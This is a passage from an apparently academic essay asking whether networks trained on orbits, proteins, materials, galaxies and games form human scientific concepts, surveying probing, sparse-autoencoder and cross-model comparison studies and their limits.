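A designer can break the tie by requiring the variables to behave simply. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) did this with a network called SciNet. The team gave it the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict those directions at later times. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime.

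SciNet has three parts. An encoder turns the first observation into a few hidden numbers, a second part moves those numbers forward in time, and a decoder turns them back into the directions seen from Earth. The decoder sees only the hidden numbers for the week in question. Iten and colleagues also forced the hidden numbers to change in a very simple way. As *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes the assumption, they must evolve uniformly:

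r(next week) = r(this week) + b

where b is the same every week.

This requirement explains much of why SciNet found Sun-centred angles. If we treat the orbits as circles, the Earth moves about 6.9 degrees around the Sun each week and Mars about 3.7 degrees, so both angles grow by a fixed amount and meet the requirement. The direction of Mars as seen from Earth does not meet it, because Mars appears to move backwards for several weeks whenever the Earth overtakes it. The Sun's direction as seen from Earth also grows steadily, since it is always opposite the Earth's direction as seen from the Sun. One of the two Sun-centred angles was therefore already in the data, and SciNet's achievement was to find the other.

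Iten and colleagues report that SciNet stored linear combinations of the two Sun-centred angles, not the angles themselves. A review, *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), puts the prediction error below 0.4% but slightly overstates the result by saying that the two hidden numbers hold the angles themselves. Requiring the hidden numbers to change by a fixed amount cannot separate the angles from their mixtures, because the sum of the two angles also grows by a fixed amount, about 10.6 degrees a week.

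*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* repeated the experiment and again found linear combinations. It also tested different numbers of hidden variables, and two predicted far better than one, while three or four were only slightly better than two. Here too, it is easier to establish how many variables there are than which ones they are.

SciNet arrived at a Sun-centred description partly because its designers required its variables to change steadily, which they describe as a typical requirement in physics. The solar system determined which variables could meet that requirement. Because the requirement doesn't involve the Sun, the result is still some evidence that the Sun-centred description is objective for learners who value simple laws of change.

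### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) dropped such demands and trained an ordinary transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits. The training data were ten million sequences, each giving the positions of up to ten planets around a star. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, so the network could predict positions as a language model predicts words.

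The predictions were excellent, with an r² above 0.9999. When the network predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the planet's last position.

To find out whether the network had also acquired Newton's description, Vafa and colleagues tested how it learned new tasks from a few examples. They reasoned that a learner with the right variables should generalise in terms of them. They made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of some quantity calculated from the planet's Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity. For each data set D they fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on the new task. They then compared its answers m_D for pairs of orbits:

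I(x₁, x₂) = −(m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂))², averaged over the data sets

A score near zero means that the network gives two orbits similar answers whatever task it has just learned. The comparison was an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true Newtonian state. If the network used the same variables, its scores should have followed the oracle's, but they did not. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

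No network could have passed part of this test, because a planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit in the simulation and so cannot be inferred from its positions. Vafa and colleagues ran an easier version with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and revealed two values of the target quantity for each orbit, but the results were still poor.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity itself, using about 9,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its answers. Newton's law makes the force F proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of test systems gave five different formulas:

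| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. That reading may be too literal, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and a strange one can mean that no short formula fits. But the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the oracle's answers, so it can find the law when the answers follow it.

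In a parallel experiment on the board game Othello, networks that predicted legal moves almost perfectly were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board. The incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to represent mainly the distinctions needed to predict legal moves.

This could also explain the missing law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit in the main data is an exact ellipse, which a learner can predict without any concept of force. The test also favours learners that represent Newton's variables in a simple form. A network that stored an invertible but complicated mixture of those variables would generalise differently from a few examples and fail, even though it had lost no information.

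### Whether the test erased the physics

Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting force on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
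| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

On these figures, information about force was present before fine-tuning and almost unusable afterwards. Internò and colleagues found that, in the parts of the network that fine-tuning altered most, the activations became less closely related to a planet's speed and distance, but no less related to its mass. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

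That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than the test behind the five formulas. According to Vafa and colleagues, that larger test drew its 9,000 systems from the same wide range of star masses as the original training, and it still produced nonsense. Fine-tuning may have damaged the network there too, but narrow data would not be the reason.

A correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for a concept of force than it looks, because a network can hold force in readable form without ever calculating it. Force is proportional to acceleration, and for short time steps Δt,

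acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. Any network that linearly encodes the last two positions and its prediction of the next one therefore also linearly encodes the acceleration, however it made the prediction. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe also doesn't show that the network uses Newton's law. It contains a 1/r² term, as Newton's law does, but adds it to a leftover function of distance and mass instead of multiplying it by the masses. They describe the formula as an approximation.

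The two results may therefore be compatible. The probe shows that the network contains information closely related to force, while the fine-tuning test measures whether the network relies on that information in a new task.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulated supernova, none of the networks predicted the gas accurately, and linear probes for its energy reached correlations of only about 0.2 or less. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had learned the new task from the fine-tuning examples, so the higher correlation was little evidence of what it had learned before.

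### Kepler's variables and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give a second reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They accept that the law was missing and look for the cause in the network's design. They identify three obstacles, and each remedy gives the network a different inductive bias.

The first obstacle is the division of space into bins. The network begins with an unrelated random code for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and could recover a bin's position from its code with an r² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Since gravity depends on distance, they consider this learned map of space too inaccurate for the network to learn the law of gravity. Coarser bins improve the map, and giving the network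 the coordinates themselves removes the problem.

The second obstacle is that with continuous coordinates, small errors build up when the network feeds its predictions back in as input. The simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

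Newton's law still did not appear. Its third obstacle was the number of past positions that the network could see, known as its context length. In Newton's mechanics, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one when the time step is short. Liu and colleagues therefore compared a network that saw two positions with one that saw 100, and used linear probes to look for two sets of variables:

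| Positions the network sees | r² for force | r² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short view calculates something very close to Newton's force. The one with the long view is closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came decades before Newton explained them. It appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along the curve. It also predicts more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

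Planetary orbits raise the same problem as the pendulum. If the star and the direction of travel are known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. Both sets of variables are human concepts that astronomers use. The data were the same kind of simple ellipse in each case, and the context length determined which description the network tended to use.

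Separately trained "AI scientists" could therefore disagree about the theory of an orbit without any of them being wrong about the orbit. Their agreement would be informative only if it persisted across design changes like this one. The short context also builds in human knowledge, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions after considering the form of Newton's equations. They argue that this is a general preference for local causes and is not specific to gravity. An earlier study by Pablo Lemos and colleagues built in much more human knowledge. According to Vafa and colleagues, it recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion in its architecture.

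Newton's variables arguably still describe the domain better. If a second planet disturbs the first, the ellipse slowly changes shape, but the rule for calculating force stays the same. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's variables would cope better with situations unlike its training data. A data set of isolated ellipses cannot test this, because both descriptions work perfectly there. Training on systems in which several planets pull strongly on each other would be a fairer test, and would show whether a network with a long context still used ellipses.

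### Shared representations of matter

Chemistry and materials science offer a broader comparison because many groups have trained networks for their own purposes. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Depending on the model, the input was the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms, molecules written as strings of letters, or protein sequences or structures. Some of the 59 were general language models.

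Human choices heavily shape these networks. Those that take coordinates as input receive a list of atoms labelled by element, so they don't have to learn that matter consists of atoms. Most of them are trained to predict energies and forces calculated with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. Any concept they share could therefore come from the approximation rather than from matter itself.

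Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models the same structures, took the activations from each model's last hidden layer and compared them with four measures:

- CKNNA, a local measure, compares nearest neighbours much as Huh and colleagues did, and counts only pairs that are among the 25 nearest in both models.
- Distance correlation uses the distances between all pairs of structures, so it measures the overall arrangement.
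- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many variables are needed to describe a model's activations.
- Information imbalance tests whether one model's arrangement predicts another's.

The last measure is the least familiar. For N structures and two models f and g, it is approximately

Δ(f → g) = (2/N) × average rank in g of each structure's nearest neighbour in f

If each of 1,000 structures has the same nearest neighbour in f and g, that neighbour's rank in g is always 1 and Δ is 0.002, so f contains the information that determines the neighbours in g. If the nearest neighbours in f are scattered at random in g, their average rank is about 500 and Δ is about 1. Measuring Δ in both directions shows whether one model contains more information than the other.

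Models that read strings and models that read coordinates agreed more on small molecules than Huh and colleagues' language and vision models did on captions and pictures. This is partly because the molecules tested were close to their most stable shapes, so the coordinates could add little that the strings didn't already determine. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and coordinate models did on small molecules. Models with very different designs also used a similar number of variables, about 5 for the small molecules and 10 for a varied collection of materials.

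The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its arrangement resembled that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. The convergence argument implies this trend, but shared training data could also produce it. On familiar materials, models with different architectures trained on the same data agreed more than models with the same architecture trained on different data. UMA Medium and many of the other models had also been trained on the collection that supplied the test materials.

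MACE-OFF, a family of models trained on small organic molecules, is an exception. It predicts the energies of such molecules well but arranges them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think its solution works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they note that a rival model does much better on a more varied test. Even so, MACE-OFF's success within that range shows that more than one arrangement can support good predictions.

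Design choices also affect how strongly models agree. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and some architectures guarantee that a model respects this. Orb V3 models have no such guarantee, but training penalizes some versions for breaking the rule. Those versions agree strongly with the architectures that guarantee it, while versions without the penalty agree weakly. The symmetry is a real feature of physics, but people built it into the models' architecture or training.

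### Agreement where the models know least

The most important result for the convergence argument comes from testing the materials models on large, complex molecules unlike their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the models predicted the molecules' energies poorly, yet the models' overall arrangements were more alike than they had been for familiar materials. The information imbalance was low in both directions, which means the models held nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that all the models were missing features needed to describe the molecules.

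On familiar materials, by contrast, weak models tended to make different errors from one another. The grouping also changed on unfamiliar molecules, where models resembled each other by architecture and no longer by training data. The training data was little help there, so the similarities came from what the networks' designs had in common.

High agreement between models can therefore reflect a shared failure to learn, as it did when several Go programs misjudged the same circular groups. Agreement supports the convergence argument only if the models also perform well on the relevant structures. Here, overall similarity was highest where performance was worst, although the local measure of similarity was still higher for familiar materials.

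Even agreement between accurate models is not yet agreement with human concepts. All four measures deal with distances, neighbours or the number of variables, and none of them identifies a variable. The pendulum shows how much this leaves open. If two swings differ by Δθ in angle and Δω in speed, then in terms of u and v the squared distance between them is

(Δθ + Δω)² + (Δθ − Δω)² = 2(Δθ² + Δω²)

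Mixing angle and speed into u and v doubles every squared distance, so each point's neighbours stay in the same order. A network that stored angle and speed would therefore get a perfect score for local agreement with one that stored u and v, although only the first has separate variables for the concepts people use. Edamadaka and colleagues compared the models with each other and did not look for chemists' concepts such as acidity or bond type. To connect the shared arrangement with a human ontology, someone has to compare it with quantities that people have defined.

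### Galaxies and the parameters astronomers use

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, made this kind of comparison with observations of galaxies instead of simulations. They tested eleven families of networks on images from three surveys and on spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. For 45,000 galaxies they also had three standard parameters: redshift (which indicates distance), the total mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass.

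Linear probes generally recovered these parameters better from larger networks. The correlation between network size and average r² was 0.51 for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for visible-light images taken from the ground. A network that did well on one kind of image also tended to do well on the other.

Borrell and colleagues then measured how many of a galaxy's ten nearest neighbours two networks share. Networks that encoded the parameters better also agreed more on neighbours, even between images and spectra, which have almost no simple statistics in common. A global measure of similarity showed no consistent relation to the parameters. Gröger and colleagues had refined Huh and colleagues' hypothesis in 2026, proposing that networks converge on which things resemble each other, but not on one overall map. Borrell and colleagues take their results as support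 for this refinement.

They also tested whether the parameters contribute to the agreement. For 21 pairs of networks, they removed the directions in activation space that their probes had found for the three parameters. Agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not reduce it. This is the most direct link in these studies between what networks share and what scientists measure. It doesn't show that the networks represent mass or redshift as separate concepts, since a mixture of the three would occupy the same directions.

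The DINOv3 family is a large exception to this trend. Agreement rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons overall, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. Its larger members were more similar to the network that had trained them and less similar to the other families. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of most later tests, so those results apply to the families in which convergence had already appeared.

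The parameters are also not fully independent of the images. Astronomers estimated them by fitting models of galaxies to brightness measured through many filters, and the images record brightness through three. Some of what the probes found may therefore be the colour and brightness that astronomers used to calculate the parameters.

Most of the networks had learned from everyday photographs or text, so human choices could have given them similar representations before they processed any galaxy images. AstroPTv2 trained only on galaxy images and still followed the same trends as the others, which suggests that the agreement does not depend entirely on everyday photographs. But it is only one family of models, and its training images came from one of the surveys in the test.

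## What a match or a mismatch shows

Everyday photographs could also explain why the networks agree about galaxies. Any match or mismatch between two ontologies can have several causes. The table compares the cases on points that help distinguish these causes.

| Case | Where human choices enter | Human concepts found | Left unexplained | Other seeds or architectures | Does the network use the concepts? | What people learned |
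|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Concept formulas, test positions from human games | Piece values, king safety, mobility, threats | Most patterns in AlphaZero's later layers | A second seed gave similar probe results, but four seeds split over a reply in the Ruy Lopez | Yes, for some: changing activations changed the moves as expected | Grandmasters' scores rose, but without a control group |
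| Go | Ladder map in KataGo's input, human commentary | Joseki, ko, pincer, atari; life only partly | How networks judge large groups | Several programs share the error about circular groups | Not shown for the named terms | Professionals' moves improved, but nobody knows which concepts they gained |
| Proteins | Choice of organisms, gene-finding software | Binding sites, motifs, many protein domains | Over 80% of a small network's features | A larger network matches more concepts | Shown for a few features, such as glycine repeats | Missing database labels |
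| Genomes | Extra DNA around genes, lineage tags, excluded viruses | Codons, exons, introns, prophages | Nobody has measured the share | Not tested for Evo 2's features | Predictions follow codons; features not tested | A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's |
| Simulated orbits | Programmed laws, demands on the variables | Sun-centred angles (mixed together), force, ellipses | Meaningless formulas for force | The number of visible positions changes the variables | Disputed | Nothing new |
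| Matter and galaxies | Element labels, approximate energies, photographs | Galaxy mass, redshift, star formation | What the matter models share | Better models agree more, but so do models that fail on unfamiliar molecules | Not shown | Nothing new |

Researchers have the fullest answers for chess and know much less about the unlabelled protein features. Those are a likely place to find concepts that people lack, but few experiments have tested whether a network uses these features.

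### Why a network might match people

One explanation of a match is that the concept is useful to any learner in that domain. Codons are a good example, since cells themselves read genes in codons, and AlphaZero's piece values are almost as good.

But a match can also come from a much cruder regularity than the concept people have in mind. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* shuffled the amino acids in sequences from six protein families, which breaks up the motifs but keeps the amount of each amino acid. In four networks, including ESM-2, the shuffled sequences separated into families about as well as the real ones, and often better. A network that appears to have learned protein families may therefore be responding only to their composition. Composition can't explain a feature that marks a binding site, because it doesn't indicate where in the chain the site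 is.

Networks and brains might also agree because they share inductive biases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that Olshausen and Field explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex by assuming that only a few cells are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has the same bias toward sparsity built in. Some of the resemblance between its features and human concepts could come from that bias rather than from the network or the domain.

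The orbit experiments show how much a bias can matter, since changing the number of visible positions was enough to replace Newton's variables with Kepler's. The helix features in both ESM-2 and Evo 2 are evidence that unlike networks can learn the same concept despite their different biases. But both networks learned by small adjustments to predict missing or upcoming letters, and no case in the table removes that common factor.

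Human choices in the data could explain part of Evo 2's match on exon boundaries, because its training sequences included symbols that joined exons. But a network trained without those symbols still had most of the related ability. Human choices in the data explain very little of the match for the self-taught chess and Go programs.

Finally, researchers may find human concepts because they looked for nothing else. This applies to the AlphaZero probes, but less to the features in Leela Chess Zero, which researchers found without a list of concepts. Searching only for human concepts explains why all the reported concepts are human, but not why they were easier to detect in the network after training than before.

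### Control tasks for probes

The comparison with the untrained network is one control for a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced another in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself from almost any activations that preserve the input. They studied ELMo, an early language network, with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

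selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural probes are equally accurate on grammar, but the neural probe could have done almost as well on nonsense labels. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. This supports using linear probes in the chess and Go studies, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

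Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. Lomasov and colleagues compared layers by accuracy when they described the later layers of a chess transformer as alien. Part of the early layers' advantage may likewise come from how easily a probe can recognise the pieces there.

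The AlphaZero probes passed a related check, scoring zero on random labels. If each position had its own random label, that check is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, because memorised labels would not help a probe with new positions. A harder version would base the random labels on a recurring feature, for example by giving the same label to every position with White's king on a given square. A probe for king safety should score clearly higher than a probe trained on those labels, which only requires recognising the king's square.

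*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls are too unlike the real task. In the real task, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal learner only memorises labels. Researchers still use the method, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the standard baseline.

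A stricter design shuffles the real labels only among cases matched on a property that might explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with probes that predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe might only detect how early a state comes. All 50 probes still beat controls whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position, by an average of 0.28 on the ranking score for one model and 0.26 for another. A chess version could shuffle king-safety scores among positions with the same pieces on the board.

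### Why a network might differ from people

A mismatch may mean that the network's concept is relative to the learner. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example in the ESM networks. A dominant direction in the networks' activations orders sequences by how well the network can predict them, from familiar cellular proteins through viral proteins to shuffled and random strings. Bigot and colleagues call this direction a nativeness axis. Any good learner should separate real proteins from random strings, but viral proteins probably fall where they do on the axis because the network saw so few of them in training.

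The training task can have a similar effect. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compared ESM-2, which predicts a hidden residue from the chain on both sides, with RITA, which predicts each residue only from earlier ones. At all nine depths tested, ESM-2's features had stronger structural locality, meaning roughly that they were more closely tied to residues near each other in the folded protein. The difference held when the autoencoders started from other seeds. This is likely because many of a residue's neighbours in the folded protein come later in the chain, so RITA cannot use them to predict it.

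Other mismatches look like finer divisions of a human category, such as ESM-2's four features for one ATPase domain. Researchers could test this interpretation by combining the features. If together they mark the domain and little else, the two ontologies differ only in detail. If the features also occur separately in unrelated proteins, the network's divisions cross the boundaries of the human category.

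Poor learning explains a mismatch that disappears as the network improves. When Parsan and colleagues compared the two sizes of ESM-2, the larger one matched more than 400 of the 476 concepts more closely, with an average gain of 0.25 in F1. The smaller network therefore probably lacked many of the concepts because it had learned poorly. KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups is different because it persisted in networks that were stronger than any human player.

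The remaining explanation is that the tool for reading the network failed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can happen, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

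The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common directions. If real networks are similar, a dictionary could easily miss a binding site that occurs in only a few protein families, even though the network represents it. The artificial data may be harder than real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues chose the directions at random. Still, the result makes it unsafe to conclude that a network lacks a concept just because its dictionary does.

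### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The features an autoencoder finds also vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other, and counted a feature as shared if it and its match had similar enough directions in both the encoder and the decoder. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on activations from the language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on activations from Llama 3 8B.

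The proportion of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had excellent descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

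Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Removing the unstable features did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more harm.

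That study used the same settings as the ESM-C dictionary, with 16,384 features and 64 active at once. If ESM-C behaved like GPT-2, about 1,600 of its features would be unlikely to reappear with another seed. The networks are too different for that number to be reliable, but anyone who claims that an ESM-C feature is a new biological kind should first check that it reappears.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions change. These features are therefore not simply noise. The runs preserve similar information but divide it differently, as the pendulum's two sets of variables do.

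Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that some features have roles that come from the autoencoder's own training goal, although the usual methods assume that every feature has a meaning. A feature that nobody can interpret may therefore be a by-product of the autoencoder rather than a concept that people lack.

### Readable features from untrained networks

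Heap and colleagues tested whether good descriptions show that a network has learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the randomised models, and had a language model describe 100 features from each. They scored each description by how well it helped the language model recognise where the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

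Like the shuffled ESM-2, a random network preserves much of its input, so it can produce features that are easy to describe, such as a feature for a single word. Features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to specific words in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that high description scores cannot show that autoencoders find something in trained networks, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing there.

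Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem with the autoencoder itself. They used the trained language model Gemma 2 but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a known concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit the model's output. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the network's activations matter, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder has divided them into the correct features.

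Some checks distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2, they found almost no features that were stable across seeds, although descriptions could still score well. When ESM-2's weights were shuffled, its features matched no Swiss-Prot concepts. Heap and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess transformers than in random ones. Matches to labels for complex properties and agreement between seeds are therefore better evidence than fluent descriptions.

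This matters most for the ESM-C dictionary, where GPT-5 described every feature. Hu and colleagues list 967 of those features under compositional bias, meaning stretches unusually rich in certain amino acids. A random network might preserve such a simple property. Repeating the description process on a shuffled copy of ESM-C would show how many of the 16,384 features depend on what the network learned.

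### How far each finding shifts the odds

Bayes' theorem offers a way to compare the weight of these findings. Take two rival hypotheses. Under "domain", the concepts are objective. Under "learner", they are learner-relative. Evidence changes the odds between the two according to

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if domain) ÷ P(evidence, if learner)

**All the probabilities in this example are invented:**

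| Finding | Probability if domain | Probability if learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a listed human concept | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| An unlabelled feature from one network reappears in a network with an unlike architecture | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| The unlabelled feature does not reappear | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Suppose the odds of "domain" start at 1 to 1. Finding king safety with a probe raises them to 1.19 to 1, so the probability rises only from 50% to 54%. The shift is small because the probe would probably succeed under either hypothesis. A network that organises chess in its own way still needs information about exposed kings, and a probe can often rebuild the human score from that information.

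If the unlabelled feature then reappears in the second network, the odds become 1.19 × 5, or about 5.9 to 1, and the probability rises to 86%. No human list guided the search for this feature, and a quirk of the first network would be unlikely to recur in the second. If the feature does not reappear, the odds fall to 0.66 to 1 and the probability to 40%.

Each additional human concept found adds less evidence than it would if the findings were independent. If a probe can rebuild one human concept from a rich set of activations, it can probably rebuild others for the same reason. The odds after finding 20 concepts are therefore lower than the roughly 31 to 1 that results from multiplying by 1.19 for each.

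The ratio of 5 is also fragile. If both networks trained on the same proteins, the feature might reappear because of the shared data. Raising the probability that it reappears under "learner" from 0.10 to 0.35 cuts the ratio to about 1.4 and the final probability to 63%. Researchers also need to choose the feature before they examine the second network, because otherwise they can search thousands of features and report whichever pair happens to match.

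None of the studies in the table of cases has run this test. The nearest attempts use text and compare transformers with Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of what it has read. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features were similar in the two. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) concludes that Mamba's architecture governs how it groups features, but the two dictionaries compared differed in size, which the paper lists as a possible confound. Since people wrote the text, human choices could explain even perfect agreement between the networks.

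### Realist and relativist readings

A realist, who holds that domains have objective concepts, can point out that mismatches tend to shrink as learners improve. The two sizes of ESM-2 and the matter models both fit this pattern. When capable networks still make errors, facts about the domain can reveal them, as the rules of Go reveal KataGo's errors about circular groups. The realist can also argue that although dictionaries trained from different seeds contain different features, they recover much the same regions of activation space. On this view, the learners have the same underlying structure, and the autoencoders give different coordinates for it.

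Someone who thinks ontologies are relative to the learner can answer that the dispute is about the coordinates. Two learners with the same information can still divide it differently, as the orbit networks did. Features in ESM-2 and RITA differ in how closely they follow the protein's shape. The relativist can add that agreement between networks is weak evidence of an objective ontology when they share a training method, as the Go programs did, or when they all lack the same knowledge, as the matter models did on unfamiliar molecules.

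Both readings fit the present evidence, but they imply different results on harder data, such as the orbits of several planets that pull strongly on one another. The realist expects networks given short or long histories to move towards using force as they improve, whereas the relativist thinks they could become equally accurate and still use different variables.

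## Whether a teachable concept is a shared concept

Realists also argue that if people can learn concepts from a network that never saw a human game, its ontology can't be very alien to theirs. Chess grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after studying its solutions, and Go professionals have played better since they began training with superhuman programs.

Some researchers accept the results but not the conclusion. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection.

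When a person learns a machine-only concept, the success could support any of three claims:

- The concept was already shared. The learner had it before the lesson, and the examples only prompted its use.
- The concept was within reach. The learner did not have it but could build it from other concepts.
- The concept is objective. Other capable learners would tend to form it too.

A concept can be teachable without being objective. Anyone who knows chess can learn in seconds to identify positions where White's king is on a dark square and Black has an odd number of pawns, but no strong player or program has a reason to form that concept. Some objective concepts may also be too hard for people to learn. The rules of chess determine which endgames are won, but computers have found forced wins hundreds of moves long that strong players cannot reduce to a plan.

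### What four puzzles can teach

The grandmasters had only four solved puzzles from which to learn each concept, and this says something about what they learned. As an illustration, suppose that each position has 30 legal moves. There are then 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sets of four answers, so the chosen moves carry at most

4 × log₂ 30 ≈ 20 bits

The four moves can therefore distinguish at most 810,000 candidate concepts. A learner who starts with many more candidates, all equally plausible, will still have several left after the lesson and can only guess among them. To settle on the right one, the learner must already find it fairly plausible. This means the concept must compress to about 20 bits or fewer in the learner's own terms.

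Describing a concept in AlphaZero's own terms takes much more information. Layer 19 of its network has 16,384 activations, and specifying which ten of them a concept vector uses requires about 118 bits, before giving any weights. A learner with no ideas about chess could not work out such a vector from four moves. A grandmaster who improved must have found a short description in human terms that matched the vector on the puzzles, but the two may differ on other positions.

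The real lessons contained more than four moves, because the players also saw how AlphaZero would continue. A continuation of ten moves by each side could carry up to 98 bits, or nearly 400 for four puzzles. Much of this would not be new to a grandmaster, since an obvious recapture carries little information. The puzzles also had no labels, so the players had to work out which ones belonged together. Even if they knew that 12 puzzles formed three groups of four, there would be 5,775 possible groupings, and choosing the right one takes about 12 bits. The limit is therefore higher than 20 bits, but the players had only a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts.

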